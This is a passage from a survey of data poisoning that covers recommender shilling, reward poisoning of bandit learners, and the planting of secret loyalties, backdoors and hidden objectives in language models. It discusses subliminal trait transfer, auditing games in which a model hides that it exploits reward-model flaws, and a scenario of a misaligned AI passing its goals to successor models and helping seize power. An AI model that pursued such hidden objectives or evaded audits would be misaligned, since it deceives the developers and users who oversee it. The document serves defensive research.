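Federated training of language models has received less attention. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried to make a model refuse requests about chosen topics by poisoning its instruction tuning. Even when 10% of clients were malicious, the model refused fewer than 10% of those requests, whether the attacker poisoned data or crafted updates.

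### Fake profiles in recommender systems

A recommender system predicts what people will like from other people's ratings, clicks or purchases, so anyone who can open accounts can add to its training data. Attackers usually do this to promote a product or demote a competitor's, and researchers call it "shilling".

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied a method that finds people with similar taste. It predicts user $u$'s rating of film $i$ as

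$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

Here $\bar r_u$ is the user's average rating, $w_{uv}$ measures how similar users $u$ and $v$ are, and the sum covers the 20 most similar users who have rated the film.

Suppose a user's average rating is 3.5 stars and only one similar user has rated an obscure film. That person also averages 3.5 stars but gave the film 2, so the prediction is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. An attacker adds three fake users who each average 3.6 stars and give the film 5. If all four similarities are equal, the prediction becomes 3.5 + (−1.5 + 3 × 1.4)/4, or about 4.2. A film with hundreds of genuine ratings would be harder to promote, because more real users would compete for the 20 places.

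The fake users need to resemble real ones, so they also rate films that the attacker doesn't care about. Researchers have used three simple kinds of profile:

- A random profile gives other films ratings scattered around the average for the whole system.
- An average profile scatters its ratings around each film's own average, which many sites publish.
- A popular-item profile, also called a bandwagon profile, gives high ratings to a few films that many people like.

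Lam and Riedl tested the first two on nearly a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They promoted 22 films and counted how often those films appeared in users' top 40 recommendations. They also attacked an item-item method, which predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of similar films.

| Method | Profiles | Fake users | Rise in predicted rating | Rise in top-40 appearances |
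|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | Random | 25 | 0.50 | 711% |
| Similar users | Random | 100 | 0.83 | 1,649% |
| Similar users | Average | 25 | 1.03 | 1,286% |
| Similar users | Average | 100 | 1.30 | 1,918% |
| Similar items | Random | 25 | 0.03 | 150% |
| Similar items | Random | 100 | 0.07 | 229% |
| Similar items | Average | 25 | 0.36 | 158% |
| Similar items | Average | 100 | 0.47 | 117% |

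Twenty-five fake users are 0.3% of the number of real ones, and 100 are 1.3%. With the similar-users method, 100 average profiles increased the number of promoted films in a typical top 40 from 0.57 to roughly 11. With the item-item method, each of these attacks left less than one promoted film per list. This method is harder to attack because it predicts a rating from a weighted average of the user's own ratings, which fake accounts can't change, although they can change which films count as similar.

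Each of the 100 fake users rated every film, while real users had rated 134 films on average. The fake users therefore supplied about 340,000 ratings, or a quarter of the total. The experiment shows that a small share of accounts can do great damage if each account is allowed unlimited influence, but not that the same number of ordinary-looking accounts could.

Attacks to bury films worked too. With 100 average profiles, the target films appeared about 75% less often under the similar-users method and 71% less often under the item-item method. But under the item-item method, random profiles meant to bury films made them appear more than three times as often, which Lam and Riedl couldn't explain.

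### Optimised profiles

Many later recommenders use matrix factorisation, which gives each user $u$ a short list of numbers $a_u$ and each item $i$ another list $b_i$, and predicts the rating as the dot product $a_u \cdot b_i$. Training fits both lists to the known ratings. A fake user who gives the target item 5 stars shifts $b_i$ so that the model predicts higher ratings for users whose lists resemble the fake user's. The attacker therefore wants the fake user's list to match those of the intended audience, and can influence that list only through the other ratings in the fake profile.

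Choosing those ratings is the same two-level problem as in other kinds of poisoning. Optimised attacks use the gradient of a surrogate recommender to improve the profile step by step. *IndirectAD* (2025) cites such attacks on matrix factorisation, on systems that produce top lists, and on graph neural networks, which treat users and items as nodes in a graph.

Attacks that optimise fake profiles only to promote an item can produce profiles that no real person would have, so newer attacks use generative models trained to imitate real users. According to *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025), an early attack of this kind promoted items well but tended to produce near-identical profiles that were easy to detect. The paper uses a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, to make profiles more varied.

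### Detecting fake users

Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of attacks by fake users. In Lam and Riedl's experiments, no attack raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 on the five-star scale. The operator could have caught these fake users by looking for accounts with thousands of ratings, but an attacker can avoid that by having each account rate fewer films. Lam and Riedl suggest getting trusted ratings for new items, because items with few ratings were the easiest to promote when the system based its predictions on similar users.

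Most detectors look for unusual behaviour, such as groups of accounts with similar ratings. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also examines the items themselves. A behavioural test that needs little computation first picks out suspicious users. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions of the items they rated to judge whether the choices make sense together. The method worked against six kinds of attack, and also against some that the researchers hadn't used to develop it. An attacker who knows about the check could fill each profile with items on one theme, though this would leave less freedom to optimise the ratings.

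Language models are also becoming users of recommender systems. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies attacks on language-model agents whose recommender selects posts by similarity. These attacks resemble planting false documents for a model to look up, except that the recommender changes what it shows as the agents interact with it. The paper's attack also takes into account biases that earlier research found in such agents. Older defences against fake ratings weren't built for this risk, because misleading content can reach the model through its feed without anyone retraining it.

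### Learning as the data arrive

Many services update their models continually instead of training once on a fixed dataset, so the order of the data matters as well as its content. Suppose a system keeps a running estimate and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new value. If the estimate is 10 and an attacker submits 20, it rises to 11. After 20 honest values of 10, it is back to about 10.1. Poison therefore has the most effect on a particular day if the attacker submits it just beforehand. The same dependence on recent users made chatbots such as Microsoft's Tay vulnerable.

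Early poisoning can do more lasting damage if the system's choices determine what data it receives. A news site choosing which article to show faces a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each option is an arm, and the system learns the reward, such as a click, only for the arm it chooses. A common method, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the arm with the highest average reward so far and occasionally picks one at random.

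*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who can alter each reward before the learner sees it and wants the learner to choose an inferior arm, the target. The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever the learner tries another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's. The learner then picks the target whenever it isn't choosing at random.

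This is cheap because random choices become rare. If the chance of a random choice in round $t$ is $1/t$, there will be about $\ln T$ of them in $T$ rounds, or 9 in 10,000 rounds and 14 in a million. With two arms, about half of these fall on the better one, and the attacker has to alter only those rewards. With $K$ arms, the total change to the rewards is at most on the order of

$$\Big(\sum_i \Delta_i\Big)\log T + \sigma K\sqrt{\log T}$$

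where $\Delta_i$ is how much better arm $i$ really is than the target and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Raising the target's rewards instead would cost far more, because the attacker would have to do it in almost every round.

In a simulation with two arms, the learner chose the inferior arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds with the attack and in 6 without it. Jun and colleagues also attacked UCB, a method that favours arms it hasn't tried much. Over 10 million rounds, the learner chose the better arm twice. Most of the total change to the rewards came near the start, when a change has the greatest effect. Lowering an arm's average by 1 takes a total change of 1 if the learner has tried it once, but 1,000 if the learner has tried it 1,000 times. The learner also rarely returns to an arm after a bad start, so its low estimate of that arm is rarely corrected.

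Later work has extended the result. Liu and Shroff devised an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner uses, according to *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020). *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proved that an attacker can mislead any learner with a standard performance guarantee, even if rewards don't follow a fixed pattern, with changes to the rewards that become negligible per round. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives an attack designed to stay hidden, in which the total change to the rewards is still logarithmic but rises faster with noise.

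These results assume much more access than a fake user has. Jun and colleagues let the attacker see every choice and reward and change rewards by any amount, which would require control over part of the company's own data system. They note that limits on the rewards would call for a new analysis. If a reward is either a click or no click, for example, an attacker can erase a click but can't push the reward below zero to offset earlier ones. An outsider with fake accounts can't erase other people's clicks, and could only choose whether those accounts click on the articles they are shown.

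## Poisoning as a way to plant hidden objectives and secret loyalties

In most poisoning attacks, the attacker decides in advance what the model will get wrong, such as the label for one photograph or the command that follows a trigger. An attacker might instead try to give the model an objective and let it work out when and how to pursue it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, is about objectives that serve a particular actor, called the principal. A secretly loyal model advances its principal's interests without the knowledge of the people who operate, audit or use it. The principal could be a foreign government or an executive of the company that made the model.

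A secret loyalty is both deliberate and undisclosed. If a developer publishes instructions telling its model to favour the company, the loyalty is open, and customers and regulators can object to it. Accidental favouritism doesn't count either. In July 2025, users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, behaviour that xAI called unintended. Kwon and colleagues cite a case of this kind in support of their argument. The Grok case suggests what a secret loyalty could look like from outside, but it isn't evidence that anyone has planted one.

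Kwon and colleagues place loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from only on a fixed trigger to whenever the model judges that the situation calls for it. The second is how open-ended its actions are, from one set action to whatever the model thinks would serve the principal. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

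| | One set action | Whatever serves the principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed trigger** | A code word makes the model praise a certain company | A code word makes the model start working for the company in any way it can |
| **Model's own judgement** | The model praises the company whenever it thinks the user is open to persuasion | The model looks for ways to help the company in every task |

The top left corner describes an ordinary backdoor. In the bottom right corner, a defender has no single trigger or output to search for, and the attacker must rely on the model's abilities.

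### Who could attempt it

In *AI Integrity*, a report on risks to US national security, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name four kinds of attacker. Each attacker's options depend mainly on access. Outsiders can reach pretraining data through the web, but most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually has to be a company insider or break in. User ratings are an exception, because some developers train on them.

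| Attacker | Data within reach | Main deterrent or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | Public data used in pretraining | Little money or expertise |
| State | Public data, and internal data through hacking or recruited staff | Diplomatic costs and retaliation |
| Insider | Internal datasets and the filters that clean them | Criminal prosecution |
| Misaligned AI system | Data it handles while working for the developer | Retraining or withdrawal if people notice |

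Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. They think ordinary criminals are unlikely to try, because ransomware and theft pay better. Among insiders, they single out executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. A misaligned AI system, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might also try to pass those goals on to its successor, which would then have a hidden objective without a human principal.

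### The case that it could be catastrophic

The most far-reaching scenario involves AI systems that build other AI systems. In the Forethought note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that poisoning could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research and development. A company might then hand nearly all of this work to AI. A secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors until every advanced system at the company had the same loyalty, and those systems could help their principal seize power.

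Such a loyalty might be active all the time or only after a password. Davidson also considers a simpler attack, in which a password removes a model's safety restrictions. An insider could then use that model to help plant a loyalty in later models. Davidson considers this attack much less worrying but possibly much harder to defend against. Forethought published Davidson's note as rough work for discussion, and each step of the scenario depends on the one before it.

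Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional disaster in 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the leading US technology companies and Chinese intelligence poisons a widely used coding agent. The agent adds subtle security flaws to American software for nine months, after which nobody can tell which code is safe. The agent is closer to a backdoored model than to a fully loyal one, and the scenario doesn't require AI to run its own research. The danger comes from the number of organisations that depend on the same model.

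The 2026 post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once. Training has to produce the loyalty the attacker intended, the model has to be able to hide it, and the model needs enough ability and access to act on it. To meet the third condition, a model would have to be able to automate AI research, persuade people with superhuman skill, or control physical systems such as robots. The post says automated research will probably come first and calls superhuman persuasion speculative.

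### Reasons for doubt

A broad loyalty may need far more poisoned data than a fixed trigger, because the model has to recognise opportunities unlike any in its training data and choose a suitable action each time, rather than link one cue to one response. Even single actions differ greatly in how hard they are to plant. About 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish response, but the harmful command that Hu and colleagues tied to a rare trigger was still unreliable with 50,000. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to submit about 38 million comments to get 50,000 into a corpus.

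On the other hand, a large model already contains information about the major governments and companies and their goals, so training would only have to add the disposition to serve one of them. It is still unclear how much data it would take to instill a broad loyalty.

Poisoning pretraining data may also be too imprecise. Banerjee and Aarne point out that outsiders can't control whether their data gets through the filters or affects the model as intended, and they doubt that such an indirect method can produce the precise changes a sophisticated loyalty may require. Later training could then weaken the loyalty, as it weakened the company preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

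Even an attacker with full access might give a model a different loyalty from the one intended. In one experiment, models fine-tuned on insecure code became malicious in ways unrelated to programming. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the example of an attempt to make a model favour North Korea's leader, which could instead make it support authoritarian governments in general and so be much easier to notice. However, the post finds little evidence so far that this problem would stop an attacker.

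Concealment is also difficult. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor this text as well as the model's messages to other AI systems. A closely monitored model may therefore lack the private thoughts and channels that a human spy has. Developers could lose some of this advantage as models become more capable.

In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker, but thought they might soon acquire them. In January, Davidson thought that audits based on a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty in then-current models. That estimate looks too confident for narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained one into a model and found that such audits mostly missed it, while monitoring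 the training data detected it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Monitoring the data works only if the poison leaves recognisable signs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the standard example, recounted in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model built on the same base model trains on the numbers and also comes to prefer owls.

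A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its output on number tasks is $a + b$, and its liking for owls is $a$. Someone creates a teacher by raising $a$ to 1, which also changes its number output to 1. A student that starts with the original parameters now trains only to match that output:

$$\min_{a,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 1)^2$$

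Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts and stops at $a = b = 1/2$. The student acquires half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data contained only numbers. In another model family, the parameters that control number tasks might not affect the preference for owls, in which case the same training would not transfer it.

More complex traits can also pass between models with the same base, but only partly. Dubiński and colleagues found that students picked up new skills, a backdoor and a tendency to cheat at chess, but always to a lesser degree than their teachers. In one test, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on unrelated answers from a teacher that scored 95.2%. When the teacher was a Qwen model and the student a Nemotron model, the student scored 9.5%, almost the same as a control, which scored 9.3%.

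Other experiments also found little or no transfer across model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that Qwen students trained on numbers from OLMo teachers named the teacher's favourite animal no more often than before. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found some transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They trained students on number sequences under many settings and counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than in any control. The last column shows the median rise across those runs in the probability of naming the animal.

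| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and no model in the table has much more than a billion. The rare large effects also matter to a defender. In one run, the preference rose by 61 points even though the two models had different starting parameters and data orders. In a second set of experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, and models with a shared origin had no consistent advantage. Developers often use this method to train one model to imitate another, but an outsider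 who plants text doesn't supply such probabilities.

The student's training method also has a large effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training changed only a very small set of added parameters. Developers therefore can't assume that restricting how much a model changes will keep hidden traits out.

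Subliminal learning is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for cities, animals and colours, and found that similar traits rose together. Some related traits often rose more than the one the teacher was meant to pass on. If loyalties behaved the same way, a student might favour several similar countries or politicians, and that would make a poor secret loyalty.

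Attacks that use ordinary text can transfer between model families more easily. Banerjee and Aarne were particularly concerned about the *Phantom Transfer* attack of Draganov and colleagues, because an AI judge told exactly how it worked still couldn't filter out the poison. But Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies found subtle traces of the planted preference in this data, which AI judges and people could often identify by reading it. Those traces may also explain why the attack works across model families. A planted preference is still far from a loyalty that involves planning.

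The most direct risk is therefore that a developer's own model passes on a secret loyalty through the training data it writes for later models built on the same base model. A filter that looks for suspicious words might miss this data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, so that developers can take extra care with data from closely related models.

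### Finding an objective after training

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a planted objective is the "auditing game" that Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the reward models used in preference training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with access to the model's parameters and samples of its training data succeeded. The fourth team could only query the model and failed despite extensive efforts.

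The result supports giving auditors more than chat access, though four teams are a small sample. The successful teams had both the model's parameters and its training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The hidden objective also didn't serve any particular person or group, so it wasn't a secret loyalty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) later detected the hidden behaviour in Anthropic's model with 96% accuracy, compared with a reported baseline near zero. Its method trains a second, honest persona that has access to the model's internal states and reports on what the main persona did.

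In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a wider range of behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised the success rate to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less.

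These averages cover all 14 behaviours, several of which appear in ordinary conversation, so they don't measure how often audits find a loyalty. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might do better. Success also depended on how the behaviour was planted. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. This is encouraging for defence against outsiders, who can supply planted documents more easily than other kinds of poison. But AuditBench added the documents by fine-tuning, and poison from pretraining might be harder to detect.

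### Proposed defences

Davidson's note sorts defences by how well a company protects its systems. Under Plan A, the company stops anyone from secretly replacing a model that is in use, audits its models, and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data. Plan B leaves out the records. Plan C also leaves out the protection against replacement, so an attacker could swap in a disloyal model without poisoning any data. Davidson suspected in January 2026 that leading companies were at Plan C.

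The note recommends spending about 55% of additional research effort on Plan B, 40% on Plan A and 5% on Plan C. In this research, one team would try to plant hidden behaviour in test models and another would try to find or remove it. The defenders could train several passwords of their own into a model and then train them out, hoping this also removes the attacker's. Huang, Puri and colleagues removed almost all the backdoors in their software agents with a similar method, but a loyalty could be much harder to erase.

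Kwon and colleagues also call for test models with artificial loyalties, and for research on whether existing defences work on them and whether a loyalty can be removed after training. They think defenders can make use of the fact that a secret loyalty has a principal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 if every technical insider at the leading companies counts. Auditors could test for loyalty to each one, whereas nobody can list every possible trigger or every way a model might become misaligned by accident. Each test would still have to cover many situations, and the list would miss an unexpected principal.

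Banerjee and Aarne propose combining secure infrastructure and audits of data and models with "AI control", which means limiting and monitoring a model in use in case it is compromised. They want the US government to organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test companies' security and private specialists try to poison frontier models. They also call for voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing threat information, and new government research programmes.

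They also suggest buying AI from several developers and having the models check one another's work. This could expose a secret loyalty because an attacker is unlikely to have compromised every company. It would fail if one company's models became so much better than the rest that no rival could check them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* considers such a lead more likely than not.

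## Poisoning seen in practice and how closely experiments resemble it

Secret loyalties remain hypothetical, but there are many reports of people poisoning AI systems in simpler ways. Three questions help to judge such a case:

- Did someone deliberately change data that a developer collects for training?
- Did a model train on the changed data?
- Did anyone trace the model's behaviour to that data, for instance by showing that a model trained without it behaves differently?

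Many reported cases fail this test because the chatbot got the false claim from a web search, not from its training data. Timing often shows this, because training and releasing a large language model usually takes months. A false claim that appears in answers a day after it was published almost certainly came through search.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a web page with a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the ranking in less than 24 hours. That is far too fast for the page to have reached them through training, so this is not a case of training-data poisoning, despite the post's title.

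The table applies the three questions to the best-known cases.

| Case | Training data changed? | Model trained on it? | Behaviour traced to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes, if Tay learned from users' messages | Not publicly known | Only in part |
| False reports to Gmail's spam filter, 2017–18 | Yes | Probably | No |
| Pravda network | Probably | Not publicly known | No, search explains the known effects |
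| Poison Fountain, 2026 | Attempted | Not publicly known | No |
| Reddit group's false story, 2026 | Attempted | Not publicly known | No, it appeared in a search summary |

### Tay and spam filters

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, on 23 March 2016. Users bombarded it with abuse, and it began to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft shut it down after about 16 hours and blamed a coordinated attack. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites the case as an example of deliberately poisoned training data.

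That description may be only partly right. Many of the offensive tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let users make Tay post their own words and required no training. Other replies, including one that denied the Holocaust, weren't copies, but it is unclear from public accounts whether Tay had learned them from its attackers.

Spam filters offer a clearer example of tampering, because many of them learn from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, described at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's filter, in which spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate. The attack Nelson and colleagues demonstrated in 2008 had the opposite aim of making a filter block legitimate mail. Bursztein's account shows that criminals try to poison training data, but not that they succeed.

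### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, and researchers suspect the articles are aimed at AI systems. The suspected tactic, which researchers call "LLM grooming", is to get false claims into training data or into the search results that chatbots use.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, brought the network to wide attention in March 2025. According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Gizmodo reports that the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. Seven of the chatbots cited the network's articles directly.

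Gizmodo also wrote that the articles were now part of the ten largest AI models, but NewsGuard's evidence doesn't show that. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. A chatbot's direct citation of an article also suggests that it had just found the article through search.

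*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports an April 2025 test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Researchers asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute. All 34 of those answers were to very specific questions, and none were to questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mainly unreliable ones.

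They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and not separating claims a chatbot repeated from claims it flagged as disinformation. Their own test was small, and they couldn't inspect any model's training data. A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, since a propagandist can deliberately publish stories on subjects nobody else covers.

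The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) looked for this in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both with web search, about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%, including answers that then questioned it. Of the answers that repeated the claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20% and 34% of each model's total answers.

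GDI also blocked 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. Across 34 matched questions, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 to 1, but about as many answers as before agreed with the false claim. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

| Test | Questions about | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 of the network's false stories | Repeated the story | 34% |
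| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025 | A mix of broad and very specific claims | Supported the claim | 5% |
| GDI, 2026 | Subjects with little reliable coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70–71% |

The results differ so much partly because the researchers asked different kinds of questions and counted different things. None of the studies measured how often ordinary users see such claims.

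A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), comes closer to that. It analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian-language answers and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The Pravda network supplied 1% of these citations, and most of the rest came from openly Russian state media and institutions. The share didn't rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

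Other Russian operations seem to work the same way. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified claims from a front organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Demos calls this "RAG poisoning", an accurate name because the method targets retrieval rather than training.

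Some of the Pravda network's articles have probably also entered training corpora, since crawlers can collect them like any other pages. But nobody has publicly shown that a model repeats a Pravda story because the story was in its training data. A useful test would be to switch off web search and compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with the network's articles and one without.

### Poisoning as protest

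Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. Website owners can hide links to its faulty code in their pages for AI crawlers to follow. Artists who use Nightshade mostly want to protect their work, whereas this project's organisers want to damage AI itself. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes their statement that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species. A member told The Register that regulation can't stop a technology already available worldwide, which leaves only "weapons". The same person said members of the project work for major US AI companies.

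Critics doubt that the project will work. In atomic128's forum thread *Poison Fountain*, one commenter argues that predictions that bad data will degrade models assume researchers do nothing about it, and points out that new models have kept improving. Scale is also a problem. Halder and colleagues found that general damage to a language model depends on the poison's share of the training tokens, so a few thousand pages would hardly affect a corpus of trillions of tokens. Zhang and colleagues found deliberately misleading pages in Common Crawl, but that doesn't show that any developer trained on them.

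Others object to the aim. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a huge risk of collateral damage. If the faulty code got into a coding assistant, for example, the bugs would affect its users and everyone who relied on their software. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that manipulating AI systems is often easy, but finds it hard to see this as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or to the flood of machine-made content online.

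A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI has had a more visible effect. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026, and the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo temporarily presented this as fact. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), the error appears to have been corrected. The summary answered a question about current news, so the false story most likely reached it through search.

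Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts were clearly satire. Most human readers would have seen the joke, but the summary left out the context that made it obvious. Robbie Ford of Monash University compared the group's methods to those of companies that write web content so that AI systems will mention their brands. If that comparison is right, commercial promotion may become a larger source of planted text than protest, and it may be harder to classify as an attack.

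### What developers and practitioners report

AI developers have disclosed little about attacks on their training data, but one paper describes an effort at prevention. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, filtered Russian-language data for state propaganda and excluded the Pravda network along with other domains under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier language model trained with such filtering. The filtering shows that at least one developer takes the threat seriously, but it doesn't show that the network's articles had harmed a model.

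Some newer cases meet all three conditions but are demonstrations. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) in an hour for less than $100. She was both the attacker and the trainer, so she didn't have to get any data past a developer. By contrast, Huang, Erfani and colleagues found an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions. A real model had learned it from real web data, but nobody is known to have planted it.

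No public case clearly shows an outsider changing the behaviour of a major language model by poisoning its training data. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a backdoor with a secret trigger could go unnoticed for years, and usually only the developer has the training data needed to trace it.

Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Ten named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most, making it the most common answer. But only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to machine learning security.

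In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Some had experienced poisoning or evasion attacks, though these were less common than ordinary security problems such as stolen computing resources. Attacks weren't linked to an organisation's size, its industry or how long it had used machine learning. People who dismissed a particular attack often did so because outsiders had no way to carry it out on their system.

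These answers are weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. The researchers recruited volunteers through personal contacts and online communities, and fewer than a third of participants claimed any knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Grosse and colleagues found that participants confused deliberate attacks with accidental failures. Both surveys predate the chatbot boom, so they provide little evidence about attacks on today's language models.

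### Retesting image attacks under common conditions

Because industry feared poisoning, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested how well published attacks work outside the conditions their inventors chose. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, they recreated four attacks on image classifiers in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time.

Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, target a single image. The other two are clean-label backdoors. The first alters images to make them hard to classify and then stamps a small patch on them, which pushes the network to rely on the patch. The second, the hidden-trigger attack, gives ordinary-looking images the features of images with a patch, so the trigger never appears in the training set.

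The table shows percentage success rates on CIFAR-10. The last three rows are from a common benchmark that the researchers built. It limits pixel changes to 8 out of 255 and uses randomly chosen images and classes.

| Conditions | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser, random crops and flips | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
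| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Different network from the attacker's | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Feature extractor trained on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Benchmark: known extractor | 22 | 33 | 5 | 10 |
| Benchmark: unknown extractor | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Benchmark: trained from scratch | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

Most of these changes made the setting more ordinary. The clean-label backdoor kept its 86% success rate with a different network because its original test had already used a different network. The two attacks on single images also depended on the exact photograph. When the researchers only flipped the target image, feature collision worked 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%.

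The original papers had also run few trials. If an attack succeeds in a share $p$ of $N$ trials, the standard error is

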